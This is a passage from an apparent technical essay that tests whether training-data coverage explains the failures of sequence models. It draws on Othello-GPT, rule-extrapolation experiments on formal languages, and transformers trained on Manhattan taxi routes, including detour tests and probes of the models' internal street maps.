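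In their example, there are three possible states at each step, and the policy being evaluated is always in the third from step 3 onward. At least half of the data at each step are also in that state, so the ordinary coefficient stays moderate. If the first two states are merged, most of the group's data come from the first state, and from there the policy's next state is still in the group. In the merged process, a run in the group therefore has a probability of at least (H − 1)/(H + 2) of staying there at each step. With 20 steps, more than 2.5% of runs in the merged process are still in the group at the end, although the real policy has left it by step 3. Only about one in a million recorded runs is in the group at that point, so the coefficient for the merged process is very large.

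Merging states can also improve coverage. If all the states at each step form a single group, the coefficient of the merged process is 1, whatever the original coefficient was. This is harmless if the states have the same value.

A sequence model could make a similar mistake by merging boards that allow the same next moves. In the tall-column game, a model that merged boards with 10 and 20 discs in the first column would make no prediction errors until that column was nearly full. The theorem shows that good coverage of the true states and a set of candidates that includes the correct function are not always enough. But it is about estimating rewards, so it doesn't show that transformers merge boards this way.

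### Models with the same loss

Even with unlimited data, a sequence model's training loss depends only on its predictions after histories that occur in training. Two models can therefore have the same loss on the training data and on new samples from the same source, yet continue an unseen history differently. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) calls this non-identifiability.

One example uses strings such as aabb, which follow two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. The prompt abaa already breaks the second rule, so it has zero probability in training. A model can still obey the first rule by adding two b's.

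Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on valid strings and tested it on eight-letter prompts that broke the second rule. It obeyed the first rule 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs, compared with 0% before training. They trained two more models with an extra term in the loss, one using helpful examples and the other using misleading ones. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but obeyed the first rule at very different rates on the rule-breaking prompts.

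The bound is also of little use for prompts that are merely very rare. Suppose one prompt in a million is of a certain kind, and a model gives the right continuation a probability of 1% on these prompts instead of 100%. Its log loss on each of them is 4.6, but its average log loss rises by only 0.0000046. If the test consists entirely of such prompts, their density ratio is a million, so the bound correctly allows for a large loss on the test, but it doesn't predict whether that loss will occur.

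After a legal taxi detour, however unusual, the street map still determines which turns are legal, but the grammar does not determine how an invalid prompt should continue. The researchers chose to count obeying the first rule as success for those prompts. Non-identifiability applies to both kinds of input if they have zero probability in training.

Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, ran this experiment on six languages and five kinds of model. One was the transformer, whose attention mechanism lets each position draw directly on earlier ones. The LSTM and its successor, the xLSTM, instead read a sequence one token at a time and update a memory. Mamba, a newer design, also works without attention. The fifth, a linear model, failed to learn the languages at all. The table gives the percentage of completions that obeyed the unbroken rule in three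 of the languages, where the rules are equal numbers of a's and b's, correctly nested square brackets, and an even number of a's.

| | Equal numbers: ordinary prompts | Equal numbers: broken prompts | Nested brackets: ordinary prompts | Nested brackets: broken prompts | Even number: ordinary prompts | Even number: broken prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100 | 66 | 97 | 98 | 16 | 7 |
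| xLSTM | 100 | 44 | 71 | 69 | 83 | 100 |
| LSTM | 100 | 38 | 96 | 54 | 100 | 100 |
| Mamba | 100 | 30 | 70 | 64 | 90 | 96 |

In the first language, all four models were perfect on ordinary prompts, but their scores on broken ones ranged from 30% to 66%. In the bracket language, the transformer and the LSTM scored about the same on ordinary prompts but differed by 44 percentage points on broken ones. Density ratios can't explain these differences, because the training and test distributions were the same for every model.

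The third language doesn't allow a fair comparison. The transformer's test loss there was 0.039, close to the LSTM's 0.037, but it completed only 16% of ordinary prompts correctly. A similar loss doesn't guarantee a similar error rate, even on familiar inputs. Mészáros and colleagues think the cause is transformers' known difficulty with parity (working out whether a count is odd or even).

All these figures come from only five training runs per model and are the highest accuracies recorded, not those at a fixed point in training. On the broken prompts of the first language, the standard deviation across runs was 16 percentage points for the transformer and 21 for the LSTM, so random variation could account for some of the gaps.

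Mészáros and colleagues suggest that networks are biased towards simple rules. While learning the first language, their transformer began to put a's before b's and only later matched their numbers. They propose an ideal learner that favours explanations a short computer program can express, although no computer could run this learner exactly. If real networks had a similar bias, their behaviour on impossible prompts would not be arbitrary. But the transformer did badly at checking whether a number is even, which a very short program can do, so what counts as simple must depend partly on the architecture.

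Later work has found that transformers can generalize well beyond their training data even when density ratios are infinite. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports that they can compute rules absent from training, both in cellular automata (grids whose cells change according to a local rule) and in a symbolic task. It proposes that each prediction in a sequence constrains the others, which lets the model infer the missing rule.

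Seeing more of a problem at once can also make a model do worse. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares models that write out one long chain of reasoning with models that solve subproblems separately. With enough data, the single-chain models catch up on problems from the training domain. They do worse outside it, because the extra context can make a wrong rule easier to describe than the right one. The paper concludes that "coverage can hurt", but it uses "coverage" to mean how much the model sees, not density ratios.

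### What a worst-case bound can explain

A defender of coverage theory could reply that a worst-case bound was never meant to predict typical behaviour, so a transformer's success on inputs it has never seen does not count against the bound. Jia and colleagues point out that most problems need not be as hard as the worst one, and ask whether complete runs might help in easier cases.

This is a good defence of the theorems, but it limits what they can explain. No experiment can contradict a valid bound whose assumptions hold, and an error bound of 100% is consistent with a model that gets everything right or everything wrong. Explaining a model's brittleness by poor coverage therefore requires a further claim, that errors become more common as inputs become rarer in training relative to testing. Experiments can check whether this is true.

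### Four tests of the coverage explanation

The direction test is whether broader training data reduce failures when the number of training examples, the size of the model, the length of training and other factors are held fixed. If failures stay the same or increase, poor coverage was probably not the main cause. If they decrease, either better coverage or a better representation could be the reason. It also matters what became broader, because a dataset could contain many more histories without any new states.

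The location test is whether failures are concentrated where training data are sparse. It is hard to apply to histories because almost every history in the middle of a long game is new, including those the model handles perfectly. Researchers therefore have to count something that recurs, such as positions, intersections or short patterns of moves. Failures on rare inputs would support the coverage explanation, unless those inputs are also harder for some other reason, and failures on common inputs would be evidence against it.

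The equal-data test checks whether models with the same training data and similar error on ordinary inputs fail in the same way. The models may differ in architecture or only in their random initial weights. Every density ratio is then the same, so large differences in failure rates must come from what the models learned. The transformer and the LSTM show such a difference in failure rates on nested brackets.

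When the density ratio is large, error rates must be very close to count as "similar". With a ratio of 50, an ordinary error rate of 0.1% gives a bound of 5%, while 0.2% gives a bound of 10%. The parity example shows that average loss is no substitute for the error rate.

The off-support test uses inputs with zero training probability, which are different from inputs that are merely missing from a finite dataset. A random generator of legal Othello games could produce any legal history, even though 20 million games include only a tiny fraction of them. The C5 openings that Li and colleagues removed, by contrast, had zero probability. The density ratio is infinite for every zero-probability input, so it can't explain why a model succeeds on one kind and fails on another. Feature coverage might, but only if we know which features the model has learned.

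## Othello: tournament games compared with random legal games

Othello seems to be a clear case of better coverage producing a better world representation. Li and colleagues trained the same eight-layer transformer separately on tournament games and on random legal games. The tournament games, played by people trying to win, came from two online archives of 7,605 and 132,921 games. Li and colleagues used 80% of them (about 112,000) for training. The random-game model, which is the Othello-GPT described earlier, learned from 20 million games, about 178 times as many.

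On held-out games, the top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the model trained on random games, 5.17% for the model trained on tournament games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

The tournament model therefore learned a lot about legal play, and its activations contain a rough version of the board. The best two-layer probe got 9.4% of squares wrong (about six per board) for the tournament model and 1.7% (about one per board) for the random-game model. Garg's baseline, which ignores flips, gets about 20% of squares wrong. If that figure is similar for tournament games, the tournament model probably tracks some flips but not all.

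### After a replaced move

Vafa and colleagues ran the compression, distinction and detour tests on both networks. All scores in the table are percentages, and the detour scores are the percentage of games that stayed legal to the end.

| | Tournament model | Random-game model |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0 | 98 |
| Distinction: precision | 65 | 99 |
| Distinction: recall | 27 | 100 |
| No moves replaced | 100 | 100 |
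| 1% of moves replaced at random | 66 | 99 |
| 10% replaced at random | 5 | 97 |
| 50% replaced at random | 1 | 99 |
| 1% replaced adversarially | 70 | 98 |
| 10% replaced adversarially | 1 | 99 |

The 66% score overstates how robust the tournament model is. Over 60 moves, a 1% chance of replacement per move leaves about 55% of games with no replacement, and the model's games were always legal without replacements. For the total to reach 66%, only about a quarter of the games with a replacement can have stayed legal. The score's standard error is 5 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 15% or 35%. Most games with a replacement had only one, so a single unexpected but legal move was usually enough to make the model play an illegal one later.

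The perfect score without replacements is surprising for a model that is wrong 5.17% of the time on tournament games. If mistakes occurred independently at that rate, only about 4% of 60-move games would be legal throughout. The mistakes must be concentrated in histories that the model would not produce, such as those in which a human player made a move the model ranked low. But a model that always plays its top-ranked move repeats the same game from any one start, so the perfect score may cover few different games.

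On the older measures, the two networks' illegal-move rates differ by a factor of about 500 and their best probe error rates by a factor of more than 5, so Vafa and colleagues' claim that these measures show similar performance is true only by a loose standard. The detour test also shows how quickly the tournament model fails once its opponent, or an experimenter, does something unusual.

### The case for coverage, and two complications

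Good players repeat well-known openings and avoid losing moves, so many legal positions are rare or absent in tournament records. A random replacement move takes the tournament model into those positions. Both random and adversarial replacements are ordinary moves for the random-game model, because the random players in its training data choose every legal move about equally often. The coverage explanation therefore correctly predicts that the tournament model fails the detour test and the random-game model passes.

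*Agentic Large Language Models* generalises from this pair of models to argue that a model recovers the structure of its world as far as the data force it to. This claim is broader than the bounds, because data can force a model to learn something by ruling out alternatives, which depends on what the examples reveal as well as how often they occur.

Coverage of whole game histories also can't explain the result. In a position with 10 legal moves, the random-game model's top choice is a move that random players make a tenth of the time, so after 20 such choices the density ratio for the history is about 10²⁰. The model still played almost perfectly, so its success must depend on coverage of something that recurs across games, such as local arrangements of discs.

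Random data also don't always give broad coverage. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found that random walks in planning tasks often return to earlier states, which leaves regions far from the start poorly covered. An Othello game can't return to an earlier board because every move fills a square.

The first complication is the size of the training sets. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiments with seven language models, including GPT-2, which has the same general design as Othello-GPT. GPT-2's illegal-move rate was 17.7% after training on 20,000 tournament games and 26.8% after training on 20,000 random games. With 200,000 random games the rate was still 13.6%, but with the full random dataset it was less than 0.1%, compared with 5.6% for the full tournament dataset.

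With equal numbers of games, the tournament data gave the lower error rate, probably because tournament games resemble one another and a small sample is therefore more useful for predicting others. Much of the very large advantage of random games in the original experiment must come from their number. But these figures measure next-move errors, not recovery from detours. A model trained on 112,000 random games might make more mistakes than the tournament model in ordinary play and still recover better when a move is replaced. Running the detour test on such a model would separate the effect of the data's breadth from the effect of its size.

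The second complication is that expert games can't show whether an unplayed move is illegal or merely bad. Suppose a position has 10 legal moves and occurs 50 times in the training data. If the players choose at random, the chance that a given legal move never appears is about 0.5%, so a move's absence is good evidence that it is illegal. If experts play a bad but legal move only once in every 1,000 times the position occurs, the chance that it never appears is about 95%. The position would have to occur about 5,300 times in expert games for the move's absence to be as informative as it is after 50 occurrences in random games. If experts never play the move, no number of expert games can distinguish it from an illegal one.

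A learner that had learned the general rule from other positions could still work out that the move is legal, but the records also provide less evidence for that rule. Move lists don't include flips, so a model can learn about them only from the moves players make afterwards. When a flip makes a bad move legal and nobody plays it, the record contains no evidence of the change.

This ambiguity also distorts the compression and distinction tests, which use a 1% probability threshold to decide whether the model allows a move. The threshold works well for the random-game model, which should give each move about 10% when there are 10 legal moves, and every illegal move close to zero. But a perfect predictor of tournament play should give a terrible but legal move less than 1%. The distinction test would then count that move as disallowed, which lowers recall.

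The compression test is even stricter, because a single move can fail a pair of histories and each of the 30 continuations can be around 50 moves long. A move with a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other is enough to fail the pair. Even an ideal predictor might show such differences, since the order in which players reached a board could be evidence of their style or skill.

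The choice of test boards also favours the random-game model. Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and used the boards that occurred in at least two games. Two random games rarely share a board after the first ten moves or so, so the test mainly covers random openings. The tournament model's score of 0% therefore doesn't show that it treats every pair of equivalent tournament openings differently.

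The detour test avoids the threshold problem because the model needs to produce only one legal move in each position, and tournament records show a legal move for every position they contain. Uncertainty about whether other moves are legal can't explain why the model's top choice is illegal. The detour failures are therefore the better evidence that the tournament model represents the board incompletely.

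But training on human games does not necessarily prevent a model from learning the rules. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports that the top move choice of a chess model trained on human games was legal 99.9% of the time in random games.

### What the random-game model learned

A network that passes all three tests might apply one flipping rule across the whole board or a separate rule for each part. Researchers who examined individual neurons in the random-game model in 2024 found evidence for separate rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 2024 work. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron shifts the network's representation of the board towards treating the discs on B4, C4 and D4 as that player's.

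This rule applies to a single line of squares. It is also unreliable because it depends on whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not on who owns the discs, so other neurons must correct it when it is wrong. A network could still compute the right board nearly every time by combining many such imperfect rules.

Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activity. In the layer they label 5, trees at most four questions deep explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

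Singh and colleagues then checked whether these neurons affect the output. For each playable square, they chose two lines of discs that could each make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons associated with one of them. Outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move's probability fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that line made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of positions where only the other line did. The neurons are clearly specialised, but in more than 90% of cases the move kept at least 1% of its original probability. They conclude that the network has other mechanisms their method misses.

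Local rules would help explain how the network can handle so many new histories. Every legal move traps discs along at least one line, and there are only 960 such lines, counting every playable square, direction and length. Twenty million games contain roughly 1.2 billion moves, so the average line is used more than a million times in training. A network with a separate rule for every line would therefore have many training examples for most lines, even though the training games include almost none of the possible boards.

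In the tournament games, the average line is used about 7,000 times. That still seems like plenty, but experts may rarely use some lines, especially at particular stages of the game. If the tournament model also relies on local rules, its failures after detours should involve the rarest lines. If they are just as common on frequent lines, the cause must be something other than coverage of those lines, such as an error in combining the rules.

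A network can compute the board from separate rules and still store it in a representation with shared structure. An ordinary linear probe learns a separate direction for each combination of square and colour, or 192 in all. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a different probe on the random-game model. Their probe had to build every combination from one set of vectors for squares and another for colours. It was about 99% accurate with 58% as many parameters as the ordinary probe. Edits based on it changed the predicted moves almost exactly as the rules require, even when they altered several squares at once.

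All squares therefore share the colour code. The encoding of the squares themselves is shared less, since the probe used for these edits had 52 dimensions for 64 squares. The model may also store discs in a shared format without using a shared procedure to flip them, so this result is compatible with the local rules.

### Boards with the same legal moves

The detour test measures how well a network does the task it was trained for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied whether a network also relies on the board when it learns a new task. They trained a 12-layer transformer and four networks of other designs on 20 million Othello games. They then fine-tuned each network, or trained it a little further, on 100 examples labeled 0 or 1. The labels were random, except that histories leading to the same board always had the same label.

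The researchers repeated this with 100 different sets of labels and recorded how the fine-tuned networks labelled other histories. A board without a label has no right answer, but a network that relies on the board should label two histories alike if they lead to the same board, and should not consistently do so if they lead to different boards. Each property has its own score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

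The transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A network of the same design that began fine-tuning with random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on Othello games therefore lowered the second score and did not improve the first.

The transformer scored 0.46 at telling two different boards apart when they allowed the same next moves, compared with 0.63 when the legal moves differed. All five designs scored lower when the legal moves were the same. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, and found that even when the predicted board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the right moves.

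The researchers trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Across five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. In one, the force depended only on the mass of one of the two bodies and not on the distance between them. The same procedure recovered the correct law all five times from a simple model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. The orbit model could therefore predict familiar sequences without having learned one law that it could reuse.

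The Othello result may be compatible with the random-game model's near-perfect scores on the distinction test, although the two seem to conflict. A transformer computes each prediction from the full move list, so its final layer needs to represent only the moves that are legal now. It can discard other details of the board because the model can recompute them from the list after the next move. Consistent with this, the two-layer probe's error in Li and colleagues' random-game model rises from 1.7% at the seventh layer to 4.6% at the eighth. Fine-tuning on a few examples may mostly use whatever is prominent at the end of the network, even though the complete board is available in earlier layers.

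There are also two reasons to interpret the low scores cautiously. The test used only 210 openings, all of which reach the same ten-move position through different move orders. Training on Othello games also helped considerably on more natural tasks. The transformer was 95.6% accurate at judging whether black or white had more discs with that training, and 75.4% accurate without it. This task depends on the whole board, not just the legal moves, so the network must have learned something reusable about the board.

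### Othello on the four tests

On the direction test, models trained on the broader dataset of random legal games had far fewer detour failures than models trained on tournament games. But the broader dataset was also 178 times larger and contained better evidence about which moves are illegal. Given Yuan and Søgaard's results, the difference in size is hard to ignore. The Othello results therefore support the coverage explanation but don't isolate coverage as the cause.

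The location test gives a similar result. The tournament model's mistakes occur mostly away from its usual lines of play, as its perfect games without detours suggest. For the random-game model, Cao and colleagues found that the total probability given to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58, although the top-ranked move can still be legal almost every time. Each late board is rarer in training because the same number of games is spread over many more boards, but late boards are also harder. The network has more flips to track, and few legal moves remain, so a small error about one disc can matter more. Counting how often each of the 960 lines occurs at each stage would help to separate rarity from difficulty.

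The designs differed in some ways in the equal-data test, though not in detour failures. Among the networks that Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained on the same games, the transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2 each made legal top choices 99.9% of the time. Their accuracy in judging which colour had more discs was 95.6%, 93.7% and 97.0%, respectively. Density ratios can't account for this spread, but it is small, and the networks' rates of illegal top choices could differ threefold and still round to the same figure. Yuan and Søgaard found that their seven language models learned very similar board features, which suggests that the training data strongly influence the representation even when the architecture changes.

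The off-support test produced the clearest result. Li and colleagues retrained the network without C5 openings, and it made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time after those openings, although the bound over histories allowed a rate of up to 100%. Coverage of boards could partly explain this, since other openings reach some of the same positions. But the board immediately after a C5 opening move can't have occurred in training, because no other opening produces it.

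The training games included C5 as a later move and other squares as first moves. To get the next move right, the network had to combine what it had learned about C5 with what it had learned about the start of the game. Feature coverage can explain this success if the network represents the two separately, but we can't tell whether it does from the list of training games alone.

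## Taxi routes in Manhattan: which training routes survive detours

The two Othello datasets differed in both size and variety, so comparing them couldn't show which difference mattered. Vafa and colleagues used three datasets in their taxi experiment. The middle one was ten times larger than the smallest and more varied, but the model trained on it was just as fragile as the one trained on the smallest.

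### Three kinds of training route

The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and a typical intersection has two legal turns. A ride consists of one token for the origin, one for the destination, a series of moves, and an end marker. Each move is one of eight compass directions. The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination, so there are about 21 million possible states.

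The shortest-path rides take the shortest route between pickup and drop-off points from taxi records of early 2014. For the noisy shortest paths, the researchers added a random delay to every street, as traffic might, and found the shortest route again. They drew 50 sets of delays, so the same trip could appear with many different routes. The random walks don't use the taxi records. Each starts at a random intersection and makes random legal moves, and its destination is wherever it ends.

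Vafa and colleagues trained a small and a large transformer on each dataset and kept whichever did better on held-out rides. The scores in the lower half of the table are percentages.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rides | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Model parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
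| Top choice is legal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Probe finds the intersection | 91 | 92 | 99 |
| Compression | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction: precision | 35 | 37 | 99 |
| Distinction: recall | 20 | 24 | 100 |

All three models almost always choose legal turns. They also complete at least 96% of rides between origins and destinations that never appear together in training. Of the shortest-path model's routes, 97% are the shortest possible.

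The probe's score of 91% for the shortest-path model is weaker evidence than it seems. The origin and destination determine the shortest route, so they also determine where the taxi is after any number of moves. A model could plan the route from its first two tokens and follow it without using the turns to update the taxi's position, and a probe would still find the right intersection.

The random-walk model scores clearly higher than the other two on the compression and distinction tests, partly because of how the test histories were chosen. To get two histories for the same state, Vafa and colleagues traced random walks backwards from the taxi's position. The random-walk model trained on routes like these, but the other two trained only on more direct ones. Their low scores therefore don't show how they treat two efficient routes to the same place.

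The random-walk model failed half of its compression tests, which the meandering can't explain. The 1% threshold for counting a move as allowed may be part of the reason. In separate runs with a 0.01% threshold, the same model scored 79% on compression and 97% on distinction recall. With a 0.0001% threshold, compression rose to 99% but recall fell to 11%, probably because many illegal moves counted as allowed. Another version of the paper reports compression scores of 19%, 7% and 68% at the 1% threshold, which rank the models in the same order.

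### One wrong turn

The models differ much more in the detour test than in their legal-turn scores. The table shows the percentage of rides that used only legal turns and ended at the destination.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moves replaced | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| 1% replaced at random | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| 10% replaced at random | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| 50% replaced at random | 0 | 0 | 97 |
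| 75% replaced at random | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| 1% replaced adversarially | 66 | 64 | 100 |
| 10% replaced adversarially | 6 | 4 | 100 |
| 50% replaced adversarially | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| 75% replaced adversarially | 0 | 0 | 51 |

A rough estimate suggests that the shortest-path model failed on nearly every ride with a replaced move. Its dataset has 120,400,201 tokens in 2,932,675 rides, or about 41 per ride. Leaving out the origin, the destination and the end marker gives an average of 38 moves. If the test rides are about as long, replacing 1% of moves affects 1 − 0.99³⁸, or about 32%, of the rides, and the model failed on 31%.

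A random replacement can match the turn the model had already chosen, and it must when only one turn is legal. If half of the replacements changed nothing, only about 17% of rides would leave their route, which is less than the share that failed. Part of this difference may come from sampling error, since the standard errors are as large as 5 percentage points, or from the test rides being longer than average. But the estimate still suggests that few rides left their route and recovered. Adversarial replacements, which change the move whenever more than one is legal, gave almost the same score as random ones.

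At a replacement rate of 10%, by the same calculation, 2% of rides should have no moves replaced, but 8% succeeded. Again, this gap could arise without any recoveries, because rides much shorter than 38 moves are more likely to have no moves replaced, and some replacements change nothing.

The random-walk model completes 97% of rides even when the researchers replace half of its moves. Its performance falls only under the most severe detours, and the exact score there is uncertain. One version of the paper reports 51% for adversarial replacements at the 75% rate, the other reports 66%, and Beckmann and colleagues got 63.1% when they reran the released model. In 10,000 rides they analysed in detail, about 30% of the failures were stops in the wrong place, not illegal turns.

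### Why new trips are easier than wrong turns

Shortest-path rides, like an expert's faultless demonstrations, contain no wrong turns, so the density ratio over histories is infinite after a wrong turn. The random-walk training data include huge numbers of rides that turn away from the destination and still arrive. Coverage of histories with wrong turns therefore correctly predicts that the model trained on random walks survives detours.

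But the researchers also kept every test pair of origin and destination out of the training data. The density ratio over histories is therefore infinite from the start of every test ride, whether or not a detour follows. The shortest-path model completes 99% of these rides when there are no detours, but very few after a wrong turn. The ratio is infinite in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

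Coverage looks much better if we count states instead. The shortest-path rides contain about 111 million moves, an average of about five for each of the 21 million states. Many states must still be missing, because taxis visit some parts of Manhattan far more than others, but other training rides probably reach many of the states that follow a wrong turn. Those rides show how to continue, because the last part of a shortest route is also a shortest route from wherever it begins. A model that treated alike all histories leading to the same state could therefore have recovered from many detours after training on the same data.

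Poor coverage of histories explains the failures only if the model has not learned to treat histories that end in the same state as equivalent, and we can't determine this from the training routes alone. A model that planned its route at the start and didn't update its position would fit the results well. It could handle a new trip between familiar places, but couldn't detect that the taxi had turned off the planned route.

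Streets missing from the training data are another possible cause. Vafa and colleagues don't report how many of the 9,846 streets each dataset covers. The average street occurs about 11,000 times in the shortest-path data, so most streets probably have enough examples. But some streets may not be on any of the shortest routes in the data.

### More rides and larger models

The random-walk model had 31 times as many training rides as the shortest-path model and about 17 times as many parameters. The noisy shortest-path model helps show how much these differences matter. It is as large as the random-walk model and had ten times as many training rides as the shortest-path model, including many alternative routes for the same trip. But it handles detours no better than the shortest-path model. All of its training routes head efficiently for the destination, so they contain few examples of recovering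 from a bad turn.

Beckmann and colleagues provide a more direct check on the amount of data. They trained a narrower transformer on random walks and tested it repeatedly during training. After 10,000 updates, or about 0.66 billion tokens by my estimate from its batch size, it completed 29% of rides with 75% adversarial replacements. The noisy shortest-path model completed only 0.2% after more than ten times as much training (8.4 billion tokens, counting repeated passes through its data).

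The number of parameters doesn't explain the gap either. The standard formula for this architecture gives the narrower network about 85 million parameters outside its token embeddings, the same number as the shortest-path model. In the same test, a fully trained random-walk network of this size completed 77.5% of rides, and the shortest-path model completed none.

The random-walk model may have had easier trips. Beckmann and colleagues found that the origin and destination of a random-walk ride are typically only 9 moves apart, because the walk wanders. If each model was tested on trips from the kind of data it was trained on, the shortest-path model had to travel much further. But at a 50% replacement rate, even a 9-move ride has four or five replacements on average. The random-walk model usually survived several replacements, whereas even one was usually enough to make the shortest-path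 model fail.

### A map drawn from the model's routes

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by each model's routes. They generated 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections, and an algorithm traced each one from its origin. The algorithm drew the real street if a move matched one, and otherwise added a false street to a nearby intersection, choosing the intersection from which the most remaining moves would fit. It limited the length of the false streets and the number of streets at each intersection, and abandoned routes that didn't fit these limits.

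Even the random-walk model's map contained streets with impossible orientations, such as one labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers. For comparison, the researchers made a second map from correct routes, after changing one direction in enough of them to match the model's share of invalid routes. This map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's implicit map was incoherent, and that a few errors in describing a correct map could not have produced the result.

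This comparison rules out only one kind of error. In an altered route, all the moves after the changed direction still make sense from the taxi's true position, so the algorithm can usually repair the route with a false street close to the real one. A model that had a correct map but lost track of the taxi would continue as if from another intersection, and the algorithm might have to draw a false street to somewhere quite different. The reconstruction therefore can't show whether the model has a bad map or has lost track of the taxi. Beckmann and colleagues later found a faithful map inside this same model.

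The random pairs were also unusually far apart for the random-walk model, with a median distance of 32 moves instead of 9. This isn't the whole explanation, because Vafa and colleagues still found incoherent maps when they used 50,000 routes between pairs typical of the training data. More than 95% of those routes were valid, but the errors accumulate on a single map, which can look chaotic even when the model is rarely wrong. If only 2% of the routes included an illegal turn, the algorithm would have to add false streets to fit those 1,000 routes.

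### Taxi routes on the four tests

The direction test supports the coverage explanation more strongly here than in Othello. Models trained on random walks failed far less often on detours than those trained on shortest paths, and neither the amount of data nor the size of the model seems to explain the difference. It is less clear which kind of variety mattered, because random walks add wrong turns, recoveries and new starting points at once. An experiment could keep the number of rides fixed and add only recoveries to the shortest-path data, as DAgger would, to test whether recoveries alone are enough to reduce the failures.

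The location test is inconclusive because Vafa and colleagues don't compare failures with how often each street or intersection appears in training. They did find that the shortest-path model's compression score was lower at intersections with more two-way streets. A taxi can reach such an intersection from more directions, so the model has to treat more kinds of route history as equivalent, but the intersection isn't necessarily rare in the training data.

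In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the same random walks with different objectives. Without detours, ordinary next-token training and a method that jointly predicts several future moves produced almost the same share of valid rides, 97.0% and 97.1%, but their compression scores were 65% and 32%. Density ratios can't explain this gap, because the training data was the same. When 75% of moves were replaced at random, the two models still completed 85% and 87% of rides, so a low compression score doesn't always mean that a model is fragile.

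A third objective, which also trains the network to predict its own next internal state, cut the failure rate with detours from 15% to 5%. Failures without detours also fell, from 3.0% to 1.3%, so a lower error rate on ordinary routes could account for much of the improvement.

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the training objective affects which histories a model merges. Training a model to predict further ahead makes its internal representations of histories that share a later token more similar. This can help the model recognise equivalent histories, but it can also create false connections. In a small linear model trained on the paths A→C→E and B→D→E, predicting two steps ahead strengthened a link from A to D that never occurred in the data. In a taxi model, such a link could represent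 a street that doesn't exist.

The shortest-path model succeeds on new pairs of origin and destination but fails after wrong turns, although both are outside the training support, with an infinite density ratio over histories. Its success on new pairs resembles Othello-GPT's success on the missing C5 openings, since both require a new combination of familiar parts. A wrong turn often creates a new combination too, by pairing a familiar intersection with a familiar destination. The model's failures suggest that once the taxi has left the planned route, the model doesn't represent the taxi's position in a form it can combine with the destination.

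## Taxi routes in Manhattan: what fails inside the model

The model may make an illegal turn because its map is wrong or because it misplaces the taxi on a correct map, and the routes alone don't show which. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues looked for the cause inside the large random-walk model. This model handles most detours, but Vafa and colleagues had called the street map implied by its routes incoherent. Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map of Manhattan in the model's activations. Most of the illegal turns happened when the signal for the taxi's position on that map became weak.

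### Intersections, streets and a direction to the goal

The model has 48 layers, and each produces 1,600 activations for every token. Beckmann and colleagues recorded the activations whenever the taxi was at a particular intersection, averaged them over many rides and subtracted the average for all intersections. They call the resulting direction in activation space the intersection's feature. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections in the test rides.

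The researchers then edited the activations to find out whether the model uses these features. Each test involved two intersections, X and T, that are one move from the same destination but need different moves to reach it. With the taxi at X, they subtracted X's feature at layer 11 and added T's. If later layers use the feature, the model's next move should be the one that leads from T to the destination. For 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections they could test, the model made this move in more than half of the scenes. In a sample of 200 scenes, the edit produced this move 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they added the features of random intersections. The model never made this move without an edit.

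The features also contain information about streets. When Beckmann and colleagues passed an intersection's average activations at layer 31 straight to the model's output step, it produced exactly the right set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. This output identifies which turns are legal but not where they lead. To test whether the features also encode where turns lead, the team trained a linear probe for each of the eight compass moves to predict the feature of the next intersection. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training.

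The model tracks the taxi using its own recent estimates of the taxi's position. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, erasing the position information from all earlier moves cut the accuracy of the current position reading from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping the last six positions brought it back to 91.7%. Erasing the features of the earlier moves themselves had almost no effect (99.0%), so the model doesn't recompute the taxi's position from the whole list of turns.

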